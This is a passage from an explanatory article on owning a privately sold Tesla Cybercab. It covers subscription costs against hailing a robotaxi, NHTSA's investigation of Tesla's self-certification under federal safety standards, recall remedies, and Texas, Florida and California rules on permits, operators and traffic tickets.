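This leaves out tax, insurance and electricity. Over five years, the same calculation with 59 payments gives $47,631. TechSpot points out that this is more than the price of a new Model 3 or Model Y, which can go anywhere in the country. The comparison is a little unfair because the Cybercab's fee includes tires, maintenance and the driving itself, which a Model 3 buyer would pay for separately. It is still reasonable for someone who owns only one car.

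The total depends heavily on the monthly fee. If Tesla cut the fee to $115 from the second month, as Musk would like, the ten-year figure would fall by $21,896, to $43,675. Tesla could also raise the fee, and nobody can know what the service will cost in 2036 or whether Tesla will still support the first Cybercabs then.

Tesla gains more from what it can learn from the first Cybercab owners than from their subscriptions. A thousand owners would bring in about $3.6 million a year in fees, while Tesla took in $20.1 billion from automotive sales in the third quarter alone. It also plans to sell only a few Cybercabs in December, so subscription revenue doesn't explain the first sales. It may explain sales to individuals in the long run, as Ehsan thinks, since recurring software revenue probably earns better margins than a one-time sale.

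### Why not just hail one?

Anyone in the Austin zone can already ride in a Cybercab without buying one, so owning one has to offer something the Robotaxi app does not. According to TechSpot, a crowdsourced tracker counted 278 Cybercabs in operation in mid-November, about 40% of the Robotaxi fleet.

A Cybercab frees up the same time on a commute whether the rider owns it or hails it. Enthusiasts often begin with the commute when they imagine owning one. Teslarati's *The more I think about Tesla Cybercab the more questions I have*, a post on the website's shop blog, describes a Cybercab in the driveway that takes its owner to work, freeing up 30 or 40 minutes each way.

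An owner gets a particular car that is always available, even at five in the morning or during a rainstorm, when other customers also want rides. The owner can leave a gym bag in the trunk and knows who last sat in the seat. This could be worth a lot to someone who cannot drive because of poor eyesight or age and would otherwise wait for a taxi several times a day. The monthly cost is also predictable, at least until Tesla gives notice of a change.

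A Robotaxi customer, by contrast, pays nothing in a month without rides, can use the service in any of the eight cities, and can stop using it without Tesla's permission. A group of three can ride in one of the fleet's Model Ys but will not fit in a Cybercab.

Owning the car for ten years at today's fee costs $546 a month before insurance, electricity, parking and tax, assuming the car is worth nothing at the end. If a typical ride cost $10, the same money would buy about 55 rides. A commuter who goes to the office 22 days a month takes 44 rides, so they would need about 11 more rides a month to make owning worthwhile. At $20 a ride, the money would buy only about 27 rides, and owning would be much cheaper for the commuter. A fee of $115 would lower the monthly cost to $364, or about 36 rides at $10.

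The critics mostly object to the limits on ownership rather than the arithmetic. Anderson compares a car that stops working without a subscription to an episode of *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology gone wrong. In Muller's view, buyers gain the freedom to stop driving but give up freedoms that normally come with owning a car. Her description is fairer than Dow's "useless". In its current form, the purchase is more like a long lease with a large upfront payment, except that the buyer also bears the loss if the car becomes worthless.

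For now, the offer suits a narrow group of people who live and work well inside a zone, make several short trips a day, and have another way to leave town. Even for them, the advantage of owning a Cybercab over taking a Robotaxi could change quickly, because Tesla sets both the taxi fare and the subscription fee and decides how many Robotaxis run in Austin. If it adds enough that one is always two minutes away, owning a Cybercab will be worth much less.

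## Is it legal to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals?

No federal law bans a car without a steering wheel. A manufacturer may sell one if the car meets every federal safety standard that applies to it, or if NHTSA has exempted it from the standards it does not meet. Tesla has no exemption for the Cybercab, but has certified that the car meets all the standards that apply. NHTSA is investigating that certification, and Tesla can keep selling the car during the investigation. If the certification is wrong, the sales were illegal from the start, and Tesla will owe the buyers a remedy.

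### How self-certification works

In the United States, a carmaker can sell a new model without prior government approval, as NHTSA explains in its announcement of the Cybercab inquiry. In Europe, a government authority must approve the model first. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set requirements for brakes, lights, crash protection and so on. Before selling a new model, the maker works out which standards apply, tests or analyzes the car against them, and certifies that it complies. NHTSA checks afterwards and investigates if a certified car appears to fall short.

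Federal law forbids a maker to issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is "false or misleading in a material respect". Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* that NHTSA reminded Tesla of this rule in September. A maker that took reasonable care has not broken this rule if its cars turn out to fail the standard, but it still has to recall them.

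Tesla therefore did nothing unusual when it certified its own car, as Stan (2026) notes in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*. But an unusual amount depends on Tesla's decision about which standards apply. That decision is routine for an ordinary sedan, but it may determine whether Tesla can sell the Cybercab.

### Standards written for human drivers

NHTSA wrote most of its standards assuming that a person would sit behind a steering wheel, and several refer to the driver's feet, hands or eyes. The most explicit is FMVSS 135, on brakes, which requires that the "service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." FMVSS 111, on rear visibility, requires mirrors that give "the driver" a view of the road behind. FMVSS 108, on lighting, requires turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back. FMVSS 102 requires the car to display its current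 gear in the driver's view.

The Cybercab cannot meet several of these rules if they are read literally, because it has no foot control, no side mirrors and no steering wheel to cancel a turn signal.

Tesla evidently reads them differently, though it has not published its reasoning. Lambert expects it to argue that rules for human-operated vehicles never covered a car that does all the driving itself. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has publicly made that argument about its own car without controls. It told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that mirrors, wipers, a defroster and a brake pedal make sense for human drivers, but that no human could drive its car and its software did not need the equipment to see. On this reading, Tesla can ignore the standard for brake pedals just as a sports-car maker can ignore the one for school-bus roofs.

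The comparison is weak because NHTSA expressly limits the school-bus standard to school buses, while the brake standard covers passenger cars in general, with no exception for self-driving cars.

The strength of Tesla's reading also depends on each rule's wording. FMVSS 101, on controls and displays, regulates the controls and warning lights a car is "fitted with". If a car lacks one of those controls, that part of the standard doesn't apply, so Tesla's argument is strong there. The mirror rule is harder for Tesla, which could argue either that the car has no driver who needs a view, or that the software is the driver and its cameras provide the view.

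Google raised this question about a planned car without a steering wheel or pedals. In a 2016 letter, NHTSA's lawyers said they could treat the car's software as the "driver" in several safety standards. They did not think this would let the car meet the brake standard, which requires a foot control regardless of who or what is driving. Google would have needed an exemption or a change to that standard.

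NHTSA now seems to hold the same view. According to Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal*, the agency said in its questions to Tesla that a maker cannot certify that a car without a foot-operated brake complies with the brake provision. That leaves Tesla to argue that the provision does not apply to the Cybercab.

The agency's own proposals also count against that argument. In March, NHTSA (2026) proposed to "except" vehicles without manual driving controls from the gear-display rule, which would be unnecessary if the rule already excluded them. Tesla could reply that agencies sometimes amend a rule only to remove doubt, and that a proposal does not settle what the old text means. But the agency also wrote in June that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it finishes its updates, which implies that carmakers need them until then.

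Tesla has a respectable case on some of these standards but a poor one on the brake pedal. A car has to meet every standard that applies.

### The investigation

NHTSA opened its inquiry, an audit query numbered AQ26002, on 3 September 2026, the day Cybercab rides began in Austin. An audit query examines how a maker certified a vehicle and is not a finding that the maker broke the law. NHTSA's one-page opening document, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), cites public information as the reason for the inquiry and estimates the number of cars at 1,000. The estimate must include many cars that were not yet carrying passengers, since Tesla's Cybercab fleet in Texas was far smaller.

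Tesla had told NHTSA that the cars complied with all applicable standards and that it planned to add more cars and places. The agency said it would examine the process and technical data behind that certification. In particular, it would consider how far Tesla had relied on deciding that certain standards were "inapplicable" to the Cybercab.

A week later, on 10 September, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order, a legal demand for information, with 21 requests. A responsible company officer had to swear that the answers were complete and accurate. *NHTSA Presses Tesla* (Scott, 2026) reports that the agency asked about fleet size, cities, and speed and road limits. The agency also asked about rules written for human drivers, including those on dashboard warning lights, gear displays, turn signals, mirrors, rearview cameras and the foot brake.

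NHTSA asks Tesla how the car complies with the standards without an exemption. In Request 9, the agency asks for any evidence that the car fails a standard that does apply, even from tests that Tesla considers invalid. In Request 10, it asks Tesla to justify in full each decision that a standard does not apply.

Lambert thinks NHTSA suspects the certification "can't be defended". The agency has not said so, although its remark about the foot brake comes close. Most of its 21 requests are ones an investigator would make about any car that lacks so much standard equipment.

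None of the published accounts of the order mentions a question about selling Cybercabs to the public. NHTSA may not have needed to ask one, because the federal ban covers putting a noncompliant car into commerce as well as selling it, so the same certification has to cover both Tesla's taxis and privately owned cars. Tesla had also not yet put the Cybercab on sale, as WardsAuto noted when the inquiry opened.

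Some headlines put $139 million at stake. Scott reports that failing to answer the order fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, a single continuing violation would take more than 13 years to reach the cap. Selling noncompliant cars can bring a separate penalty for each car. For 1,000 cars, at the same maximum rate, that would be:

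1,000 × $27,874 ≈ $27.9 million

Tesla typically takes in more than that from car sales in a morning. An order to stop selling or recall the Cybercab would hurt the company far more.

Tesla had until 30 September to reply and asked for eight more weeks. NHTSA gave it until 30 October, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Tesla answered, but the version it made public contains only one sentence, which declares the whole file "confidential business information". Carmakers may ask NHTSA to keep trade secrets private. Test data might well qualify, but it is harder to see why a legal argument about the word "driver" would. Prospective buyers therefore cannot read Tesla's reasons for believing it may sell the car.

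NHTSA had not announced finding any violation by late October, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (2026). Tesla opened orders to private buyers two weeks after its answers were due. An open audit query does not prevent Tesla from taking orders, because the certification stands until Tesla withdraws it or NHTSA successfully challenges it.

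### Why a hidden control would matter

When NHTSA opened its inquiry, it wrote that the Cybercab lacks "permanently attached" manual controls, which leaves open the possibility of temporary ones. In requests 5 to 7, NHTSA asks whether a human can drive the car with temporary controls. It also asks whether Tesla relied on such controls, or on other driver equipment, to certify the car, and if so, for which standards.

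Temporary controls would have made the car easier to certify. A technician could plug in a brake pedal, run the brake tests, record that the car has a foot control, and then unplug the pedal before the car goes into service as a taxi. Federal law forbids a maker to knowingly disable equipment that it installed to meet a safety standard, and NHTSA wants Tesla to explain how removing any such equipment would comply. Carscoops notes that the agency has not established that Tesla removed any.

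Tesla may have a harmless reason for using a plug-in controller. It needs some way to move unfinished cars in the factory and broken cars in the workshop, and it could use the controller for both without relying on it for certification.

The argument that the driver standards do not apply is strongest for a car that no human can drive, so even a harmless manual control could weaken it. Zoox said that its car "can never be operated by a human driver". Tesla may not be able to say the same, because its manual for emergency crews describes onboard controls. A low-speed joystick on the touchscreen, for example, would be a kind of manual control.

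It is less clear whether such a control would legally count as a driving control. In 2022, NHTSA defined "manually operated driving controls" in its crash-protection standards as those an occupant can use for sustained, real-time control of the car's steering or speed. The definition covers controls an occupant could use, even if no one does. A steering wheel behind a locked panel might fall outside the definition because no occupant could reach it. A visible joystick for moving the car slowly out of an intersection is harder to classify, because Tesla could argue that a brief maneuver at walking pace is not sustained control.

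Whether the Cybercab counts as having manual controls will still matter after NHTSA rewrites its rules. The agency's brake proposal would drop the pedal requirement only for vehicles designed never to be operated by a human. Automated vehicles that keep manual controls would still have to meet the existing requirements. If the Cybercab fell into that group, the new rule would not help it, and Tesla might then have to remove a control that is useful when the car gets stuck.

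### The exemption Tesla did not request

A maker whose car does not meet a standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption, but Tesla has not asked for one. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) reports that Tesla's Lars Moravy answered "No" when asked on X whether the yearly limit on exempted vehicles would apply to the Cybercab.

That limit is 2,500 vehicles per maker per year, which explains much of Tesla's choice. The cap would easily cover the few cars Tesla plans to sell this month and probably the whole fleet it has built so far. But Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs, and reaching the first million under the cap would take 400 years.

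In 2022 Zoox certified its carriage-style robotaxi without an exemption, much as Tesla has done with the Cybercab. NHTSA investigated, and the two sides were deadlocked for about two years before Zoox sought an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). The agency exempted Zoox's vehicles for a demonstration program in August 2025, which effectively closed the investigation. Just Auto reports that Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that its vehicles met all the federal standards.

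Zoox could not charge for rides under that permission, so it also applied for a commercial exemption. NHTSA was sending it questions by mid-January 2026 and took public comments on the application until 10 April. The exemption took effect on 31 July and runs for two years. It covers certain requirements in eight standards and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles each year, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*.

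NHTSA granted Zoox the exemption on the basis that full compliance would prevent the company from selling or deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. The agency also made enhanced oversight a condition of the exemption. It will issue "Operational Authorizations", which it may update and expand as Zoox's technology matures. The law firm Baker Donelson explains that, under this new approach, a maker can start deploying under an initial authorization and ask for changes later.

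Tesla avoids this kind of oversight as long as its certification stands. Under an exemption like Zoox's, Tesla might have to ask NHTSA before letting a private Cybercab drive in another city. That might frustrate an owner waiting for the boundary to reach their suburb, but it would also give them some assurance that someone outside Tesla had looked at each expansion.

In principle, Tesla could sell exempted cars to private buyers. NHTSA describes the exemption program as a way for automakers to temporarily sell a limited number of noncompliant vehicles. The statute also allows the agency to require a written notice to the first purchaser, so Congress evidently expected some of these cars to have ordinary buyers.

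NHTSA can attach conditions to an exemption, but Zoox's experience is a poor guide to what the agency would require of a company with private customers. NHTSA's August 2025 demonstration permit barred Zoox from selling its vehicles or handing them over to anyone else without authorization. That permit was for research and demonstration, so a commercial exemption need not have the same term. Zoox had also told the agency that it was not selling to third parties and that its vehicles would remain "in our direct control at all times". Tesla could not say this about a car owned by a customer, and would have to show NHTSA how it would keep such a car safe.

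Zoox waited at least six and a half months for an answer to its application, so if Tesla applied today and NHTSA worked at the same pace, an answer would come around midsummer 2027. Applying would also be awkward, because Tesla has already certified that the car meets the standards it would be asking to be exempted from.

### New rules from NHTSA and Congress

NHTSA agrees with Tesla that many of these rules make little sense for a car that no human will drive. By September it had begun work on eight changes to its standards. The table shows the status of the most relevant ones then.

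| Standard | What it assumes | Did NHTSA exempt Zoox from part of it? | Planned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 135, brakes | A foot on the brake pedal | Yes | Proposed in June 2026 |
| FMVSS 111, rear visibility | A driver looking in the mirrors | Yes | Work begun |
| FMVSS 108, lighting | A steering wheel that cancels the turn signal | Yes | Work begun |
| FMVSS 103 and 104, defrosting and wipers | A driver looking through the windshield | Yes | Proposed in March 2026 |
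| FMVSS 102, gear display | A driver who needs to know the gear | No | Proposed in March 2026 |

The brake proposal matters most to Tesla, because Tesla's existing argument is weakest on brakes. Driverless vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, but would be tested without a pedal, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*. After the proposal appeared on 26 June, the agency gave the public an extra 30 days to comment. It must consider the comments before issuing a final rule. Also on 26 June, it withdrew a proposed national program for evaluating automated vehicles, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

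In September, NHTSA said it looked forward to finishing the updates "in the coming months" and stressed that the existing standards remain in force until then. Axios calls Tesla's strategy a game of chicken. Tesla is betting that either its interpretation will hold up or the federal rules will change before the disagreement matters. Moravy has reason to be comfortable with that bet. On an earnings call over the summer, he described a great relationship with NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, and said he felt Tesla had "a partner there".

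A new rule would not automatically make Cybercabs built before it took effect compliant, because a car has to meet the standards in force on the day it is built. If the rule took effect in 2027, this would leave out a Cybercab from December 2026, and the first private buyers would own such cars. NHTSA would probably not want to take action over the lack of a pedal that it no longer required, but that would be at its discretion, and a later administration could be stricter.

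The agency is planning a change that would let it apply an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect. If the change is adopted, Tesla could apply late and still cover cars that customers already own.

Congress could make the exemption route more attractive to Tesla by raising the cap. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have raised it in steps to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never passed it. A draft House bill in early 2026 proposed 90,000. In September, Axios reported that the limit was still 2,500. A cap of 90,000 would be ample for Tesla's first few years of private sales, but not for the millions of cars Musk wants to build.

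### What happens to an owner if Tesla is wrong?

A buyer does not break federal law by buying a noncompliant car in good faith. The ban on sales applies to manufacturers and dealers, so any federal liability would be Tesla's. The ban does not cover a later sale by an owner who bought the car to use.

NHTSA cannot order a recall directly after an audit query. It would first make and publish an initial decision that the car does not comply. Tesla and others could then present evidence before the agency made a final decision and ordered Tesla to act. Tesla could fight that order in court, which might take years. Tesla could also decide on its own that the car does not comply and start a recall without an order.

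Either way, Tesla would have to stop selling new Cybercabs until it had fixed them, notify the owners, and remedy the problem free of charge. Under the statute, a maker can repair the car, replace it with an identical or reasonably equivalent one, or refund the price minus an allowance for depreciation. If it chooses repair but doesn't fix the car within a reasonable time, it must replace the car or give the refund. The law presumes that a repair has taken too long if the maker hasn't done it properly within 60 days after the owner brings in the car, unless the maker can show otherwise.

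Tesla is used to simpler recalls. In 2025 it had to fix vehicles whose parking lights were brighter than FMVSS 108 allows, and the remedy was a free over-the-air software update (NHTSA, 2025). A software update could probably also add a missing warning light or gear display to the Cybercab's touchscreen.

A missing brake pedal would be harder to fix. Tesla would need to fit one in a footwell designed without it, connect it to the brakes, and show that it works safely in every car. The pedal would also give the Cybercab a manual control, making it harder for Tesla to argue that the standards for human drivers do not apply. Tesla would then probably have to add mirrors, and perhaps a steering wheel with an airbag, which would require new crash tests. Refunding the $29,990 price would probably cost Tesla less than making these changes.

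A replacement would not help much either. Another Cybercab would have the same fault. A Model 3 might count as reasonably equivalent, but it still needs a supervising driver, so it would be no use to someone who bought a Cybercab because they cannot drive.

The refund might not cover everything the owner has paid. Suppose Tesla buys a car back after a year and deducts an illustrative 20% for depreciation. The owner gets back $23,992 of the purchase price. They have also paid $3,289 in subscription fees over 11 months, which the statutory refund doesn't cover. The year would have cost them $9,287 before tax, insurance and electricity.

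Tesla has other ways to avoid a refund. It could ask NHTSA to rule that a failure has no real consequence for safety, which would release it from the recall. This might work for the turn signals, since software can cancel them without a steering wheel. It would be harder for the brakes, because NHTSA would have to accept that a passenger loses nothing important by having no pedal to press in an emergency.

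A forced buyback of the first private Cybercabs seems unlikely. NHTSA wants cars like these on the road, it is already rewriting the rules they may break, and its long dispute with Zoox ended in an exemption. A similar compromise with Tesla seems more likely, perhaps with limits on how many cars it can sell or where they can drive. But Zoox still owned all of its vehicles when it settled. A Cybercab buyer would have to accept whatever terms Tesla agreed to, without a say in the negotiation.

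An owner could also lose the use of the car long before NHTSA reached a decision. A recall does not by itself require anyone to stop using a car, and people often drive recalled cars while they wait for parts. But a Cybercab runs only while Tesla permits it, so the owner could do nothing if Tesla decided to keep the cars parked. Before taking delivery, a buyer should therefore ask Tesla whether it will refund the full price and the subscription fees if a federal ruling takes the car off the road.

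## May a private owner send a driverless car onto public roads, and who answers for it?

In Texas, where Tesla plans to make its first deliveries, a private owner may put a driverless car on the road without a state permit. Texas requires businesses that carry passengers or goods to get authorization, but not people making their own trips. Florida is about as permissive. In California, nobody may use a Cybercab on a public road until Tesla obtains a permit, which it had not applied for by early 2026.

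It is less clear who is responsible for a driverless car than whether a private owner may send one onto public roads. In Texas, the owner gets the ticket if the car runs a red light while driving itself, but that rule doesn't determine who pays if the car hits another one.

### Private trips in Texas

Texas rewrote its rules in 2025 with *S.B. No. 2807*. The act lets a vehicle capable of Level 4 or Level 5 driving drive itself on public roads whether or not anyone is inside. Anyone who uses such a vehicle without a human driver to carry passengers or goods "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise" needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). They must also give the state's public safety department a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. Operating commercially without these is a Class B misdemeanor, and each day is a separate offense.

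*Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the Texas DMV's guide to the authorization system, states that "individually owned vehicles, operated for personal use, do not require an authorization."

Most trips are easy to classify. Commuting or visiting a friend is personal use. A florist who sends a Cybercab across Austin with a customer's bouquet and no one inside is carrying property for a business and needs an authorization, even if Tesla's terms allow the trip. Classification is harder when a small company buys the car and the company's owner takes it home at night, because the DMV's sentence covers vehicles that are both individually owned and personally used.

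A lawyer could argue more broadly that Tesla is transporting the passenger for profit, because it supplies the driving for $299 a month. If a court accepted this, every private Cybercab trip would be commercial and would need to run under an authorization. The argument is probably wrong, because any car that drives itself depends on software that some company sells, so almost nothing would be left of the DMV's exception.

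The act bars cities from regulating automated vehicles, so Austin could not ban private Cybercabs from downtown or set a curfew for them. The state therefore allows driverless trips in many more places than Tesla does. An owner in Lubbock, which is not on Tesla's list of cities, may legally send a Cybercab to the supermarket, but Tesla will not allow the trip.

### Tesla's authorization

Tesla has the authorization Texas requires for its taxis. The trade site EVMagz reports that a subsidiary, Tesla Robotaxi, LLC, appeared in the state's system on 28 May 2026, the day Texas began enforcing the requirement. It had registered 42 vehicles, compared with Waymo's 577, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). The Miami Herald reports that all 42 were Model Ys.

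The list has since grown much longer. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that 1,107 Cybercabs were on it at the end of November, including 285 that Tesla had added in one day. Riders had logged only 518 of them. Companies add and delete vehicles themselves, so the list is better evidence of which cars Tesla may use than of how many are carrying passengers.

Ride-hailing companies in Texas need a separate permit from the state's licensing department. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Secures Statewide Texas Permit for Robotaxi Operations Without Safety Drivers* reports that Tesla's permit was valid until 6 August 2026. Tesla presumably renewed the permit, since the company launched Cybercab rides in Austin four weeks after that date. The legislature had already removed one obstacle to those rides by exempting self-driving cars from the rule that ride-hailing cars have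 four doors.

Neither document covers a private owner's trip or is required for one. But the act lets a ride-hailing company use automated vehicles that it operates "under a contract" as well as ones it owns, so Texas law already provides for privately owned Cybercabs on Tesla's network if Tesla ever allows them.

### What must the car be able to do?

The act sets six conditions for any automated vehicle that drives itself on a Texas road. It must be:

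1. capable of obeying the state's traffic laws;
2. equipped with a data recorder that the manufacturer installed;
3. equipped with a driving system that complies with federal law, including the federal safety standards;
4. capable of reaching a safe stop if the system fails;
5. registered and titled in Texas;
6. covered by liability insurance or self-insurance.

A car could meet the safe-stop condition by stopping in its lane instead of on the shoulder, even if that blocks traffic.

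The federal condition could cause an owner more trouble. If NHTSA finds that the Cybercab violates the brake standard, the car might also become illegal to use in Texas, even though federal law lets people go on driving a recalled car. That would depend on how the act is read, because it requires the *driving system* to comply, and a missing brake pedal is arguably a fault in the rest of the car. Tesla and Cybercab owners would have good reason to favor this narrow reading.

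A business applying for an authorization must state in writing that its vehicles meet all six conditions. The DMV does not test the vehicles. Texas DMV's *Adoption of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) records that one member of the public proposed a driving test for autonomous vehicles while the agency was writing its rules, and the agency replied that this was outside its authority. The agency gave the same answer when Austin asked it to make companies disclose when their vehicles have no driver controls.

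A private car does not even need the written statement. Texas DMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026), a handout for police, goes further and says that the act's requirements and enforcement processes "do not apply to personal use". Taken literally, this would mean that a private Cybercab does not need a recorder or even insurance.

The information sheet can't override the statute, which applies the six conditions to automated vehicles in general and requires commercial operators to get authorization "in addition". An owner should therefore assume that all six apply.

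The handout is right, however, about the DMV's powers. If a company's vehicle is likely to cause serious injury, the agency can restrict or revoke the company's authorization after giving it notice and time to correct the problem. The company can ask for a review within 10 days and then for a hearing. If no hearing takes place within about two months, the authorization is restored automatically. A private owner has no authorization for the DMV to revoke. Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) describes a complaint process, but it is also only for commercially operated vehicles.

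If a software update made private Cybercabs unsafe at a certain kind of intersection, police could ticket the owners one at a time, and NHTSA could begin the slow process of forcing a recall. Tesla could protect Texans fastest by switching the cars off.

### Who is the operator, and who gets the ticket?

Under Texas law, the driving system is the car's operator whenever it is switched on, so the person inside needs no driver's license. This could be the Cybercab's greatest attraction for someone who is blind or has given up driving. The car may also legally travel empty, though Tesla restricts that by contract.

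When a car drives itself, the act assigns any traffic ticket to the holder of the DMV authorization the car is running under. If the car is not running under one, the owner gets the ticket. For example, if two driverless Cybercabs, one a Tesla Robotaxi and the other privately owned, made the same illegal left turn in Austin, Tesla would get the ticket for the Robotaxi. The private owner would get the other ticket, even if they were not in the car.

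The older Texas law might have been better for owners. Before the 2025 act, it treated "the owner of the automated driving system" as the operator for traffic offenses. Tesla could plausibly have been that owner, because a Cybercab buyer gets the software only by subscription. The 2025 act instead assigns the ticket to the owner of the vehicle, who is clearly the buyer.

The new wording is practical for police officers, who can look up a car's registered owner but not its software license. It is harder to justify as a safety measure, because a fine is meant to encourage better driving and the private owner who receives it cannot improve how the Cybercab drives, while Tesla can. Tesla could fix this by agreeing to pay for any tickets its software causes. That would cost the company very little if the software drives as well as it claims.

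The act does not make explicit who is driving when a Tesla employee moves a stranded car remotely. Austin asked the DMV whether such a car counts as having a human driver. The agency answered that the act defines a "human driver" as a person *in* the vehicle, so a remote operator is not one. But if the employee is steering, the driving system may not be "engaged", and then the rule that makes the software the operator would not apply either. The sensible answer is that the employee is driving.

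### Can an owner ride home drunk?

The 2025 act does not mention alcohol. A drunk Cybercab owner would most naturally count as a passenger, as in a taxi, because the software is the operator and the owner has no steering wheel.

There is some doubt because Texas courts have interpreted "operating" broadly in drunk-driving cases, to include acts that merely enable a vehicle's use. An owner who touches "Start Ride" has arguably done that. The DMV's handout also describes the operator as the entity or person "who causes the Automated Driving System to engage". That description does not match the statute, and the DMV wrote it for commercial fleets, but a police officer may have read it before stopping the car.

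The owner would probably win this argument, because it would make little sense to prosecute drunk people for getting into a car that they cannot drive and that makes them safer. But the act's rule about operators concerns compliance with "traffic or motor vehicle laws", and Texas's drunk-driving offense is in the Penal Code, so the rule may not cover it. Until a court or the legislature settles the question, an owner who is arrested may have to hire a lawyer to argue the point.

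The answer would also be less reassuring for a Cybercab with onboard controls, because an owner who had been drinking and used a joystick to move the car out of an intersection would be driving in the ordinary sense.

### Florida

Florida reached much the same position earlier, mostly through a 2019 law. Florida Statutes' *Autonomous vehicles; operation; compliance with traffic and motor vehicle laws; testing* (2024) allows a fully autonomous vehicle to operate with nobody inside and requires no licensed human operator. The driving system is the operator when it is engaged. Florida Statutes' *Exemption* (2023) exempts such trips from the driver's license chapter. Local governments may not impose their own taxes or requirements.

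The main section of Florida's law does not require a permit for private trips, but it subjects robotaxi networks to the state's ride-hailing laws and to special insurance requirements. Florida, like Texas, therefore regulates the taxi business more closely than the car. A separate section requires autonomous vehicles registered in Florida to meet federal standards, so an adverse NHTSA finding could cause problems for owners in Miami as well.

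A Florida owner who has been drinking is in a slightly stronger legal position than a Texas owner who has. Florida's rule that the software is the operator applies throughout the chapter that contains the drunk-driving offense, "unless the context otherwise requires". A prosecutor could still argue that the owner was in "actual physical control" of the car, which Florida law also covers, but that argument would be difficult to make about a car without controls.

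Florida law is more specific than Texas law about remote driving. It requires a remote human operator to be in the United States and hold an American driver's license, according to a Florida Senate summary. It also exempts fully autonomous vehicles from certain duties after a crash, such as giving information and rendering aid, but an owner who is in the car and unhurt should still help.

The Florida section on autonomous vehicles does not specify who receives a traffic ticket. The software is the legal operator, so a police officer would presumably have to choose between ticketing the registered owner and ticketing Tesla.

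### California

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines "deployment" as any use of an autonomous vehicle on public roads outside an approved testing program. That includes a private commute. The article bars deployment until the manufacturer has applied for a permit and the agency has approved it, so an owner who had a Cybercab trucked from Austin to Los Angeles could not legally let it drive there.

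Mercedes-Benz has shown that California's permit system can accommodate privately owned cars. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists it among three companies with deployment permits. Mercedes could offer its Level 3 system only on certain freeways, in daylight and at up to 40 miles per hour. A Cybercab, by contrast, would have to qualify as a vehicle with no driver.

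Before a maker of ordinary-sized cars can get such a permit, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and then another 50,000 without one. Sierra Daily News reported these requirements when the California DMV announced the current rules in April 2026. The maker must also submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, covering topics from cybersecurity to the risks of its artificial intelligence. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it. The application also includes reports of the past year's collisions, sudden braking and immobilized vehicles.

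The nearly 2 million unsupervised miles that Tesla had driven in Texas and Florida by October do not satisfy the mileage requirement, because the test miles must be driven under a California permit. But 50,000 miles is not much for Tesla. Its fleet had 380,000 unsupervised miles in July, so it averaged around 18,000 a day over the following three months:

(2,000,000 − 380,000) ÷ 90 ≈ 18,000

At that pace the fleet would cover 50,000 miles in about three days. The rest of the application would take much longer, and Tesla would have to disclose far more about its software to a regulator than Texas requires.

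By early 2026 Tesla had taken only the first step on this route. NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock* cites a California DMV spokesperson who said Tesla had only the entry-level permit, for testing with a person in the driver's seat, and had applied for nothing more. Electrek (2026) quotes an official of the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, who thought Tesla had no DMV permit. The DMV is the better authority on its own permits, and the official was probably thinking of the driverless ones. Tesla does hold the commission's charter-carrier permit, the kind limousine companies use, which lets it charge for rides with human drivers, as it does in the Bay Area.

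A private owner who charges no fares would not need the commission's approval. The DMV permit would be enough, but only Tesla can apply for it.

California would also make Tesla's operating boundary legally binding. The manufacturer must state where and under what conditions its vehicles are designed to drive themselves, and certify that they cannot do so outside those limits. Tesla can change its operating area in Texas whenever it likes, but going beyond the approved conditions in California would require an amended permit, with 25,000 more test miles and an updated safety case.

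If nobody is in the driver's seat, California's vehicle code treats whoever causes the autonomous technology to engage as the operator. This rule is awkward for a car with no conventional driver's seat, and how it applies to licensing and alcohol rules has not yet been tested with a Cybercab owner. For traffic violations, a 2024 law lets police send a notice to the manufacturer, which must then report it to the DMV.

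| | Texas | Florida | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a permit for private trips? | Nobody | Nobody | The maker |
| Who is the operator? | The driving system | The driving system | Whoever starts the system, if nobody is in the driver's seat |
| Does the owner need a license to ride? | No | No | Unsettled |
| Must the owner be sober? | Probably not | Probably not | Unsettled |
| May the car travel empty? | Yes | Yes | Only if the maker has a permit for driverless cars |
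| Who hears about a traffic violation? | The owner gets the ticket | The statute does not specify | The maker gets a notice |

### Who pays for a crash?

Tesla requires Cybercab owners to buy their own insurance, although its software does all the driving. Muller points out that this leaves open how Tesla and the owner would divide liability. Three areas of law affect the answer, and people often confuse them.

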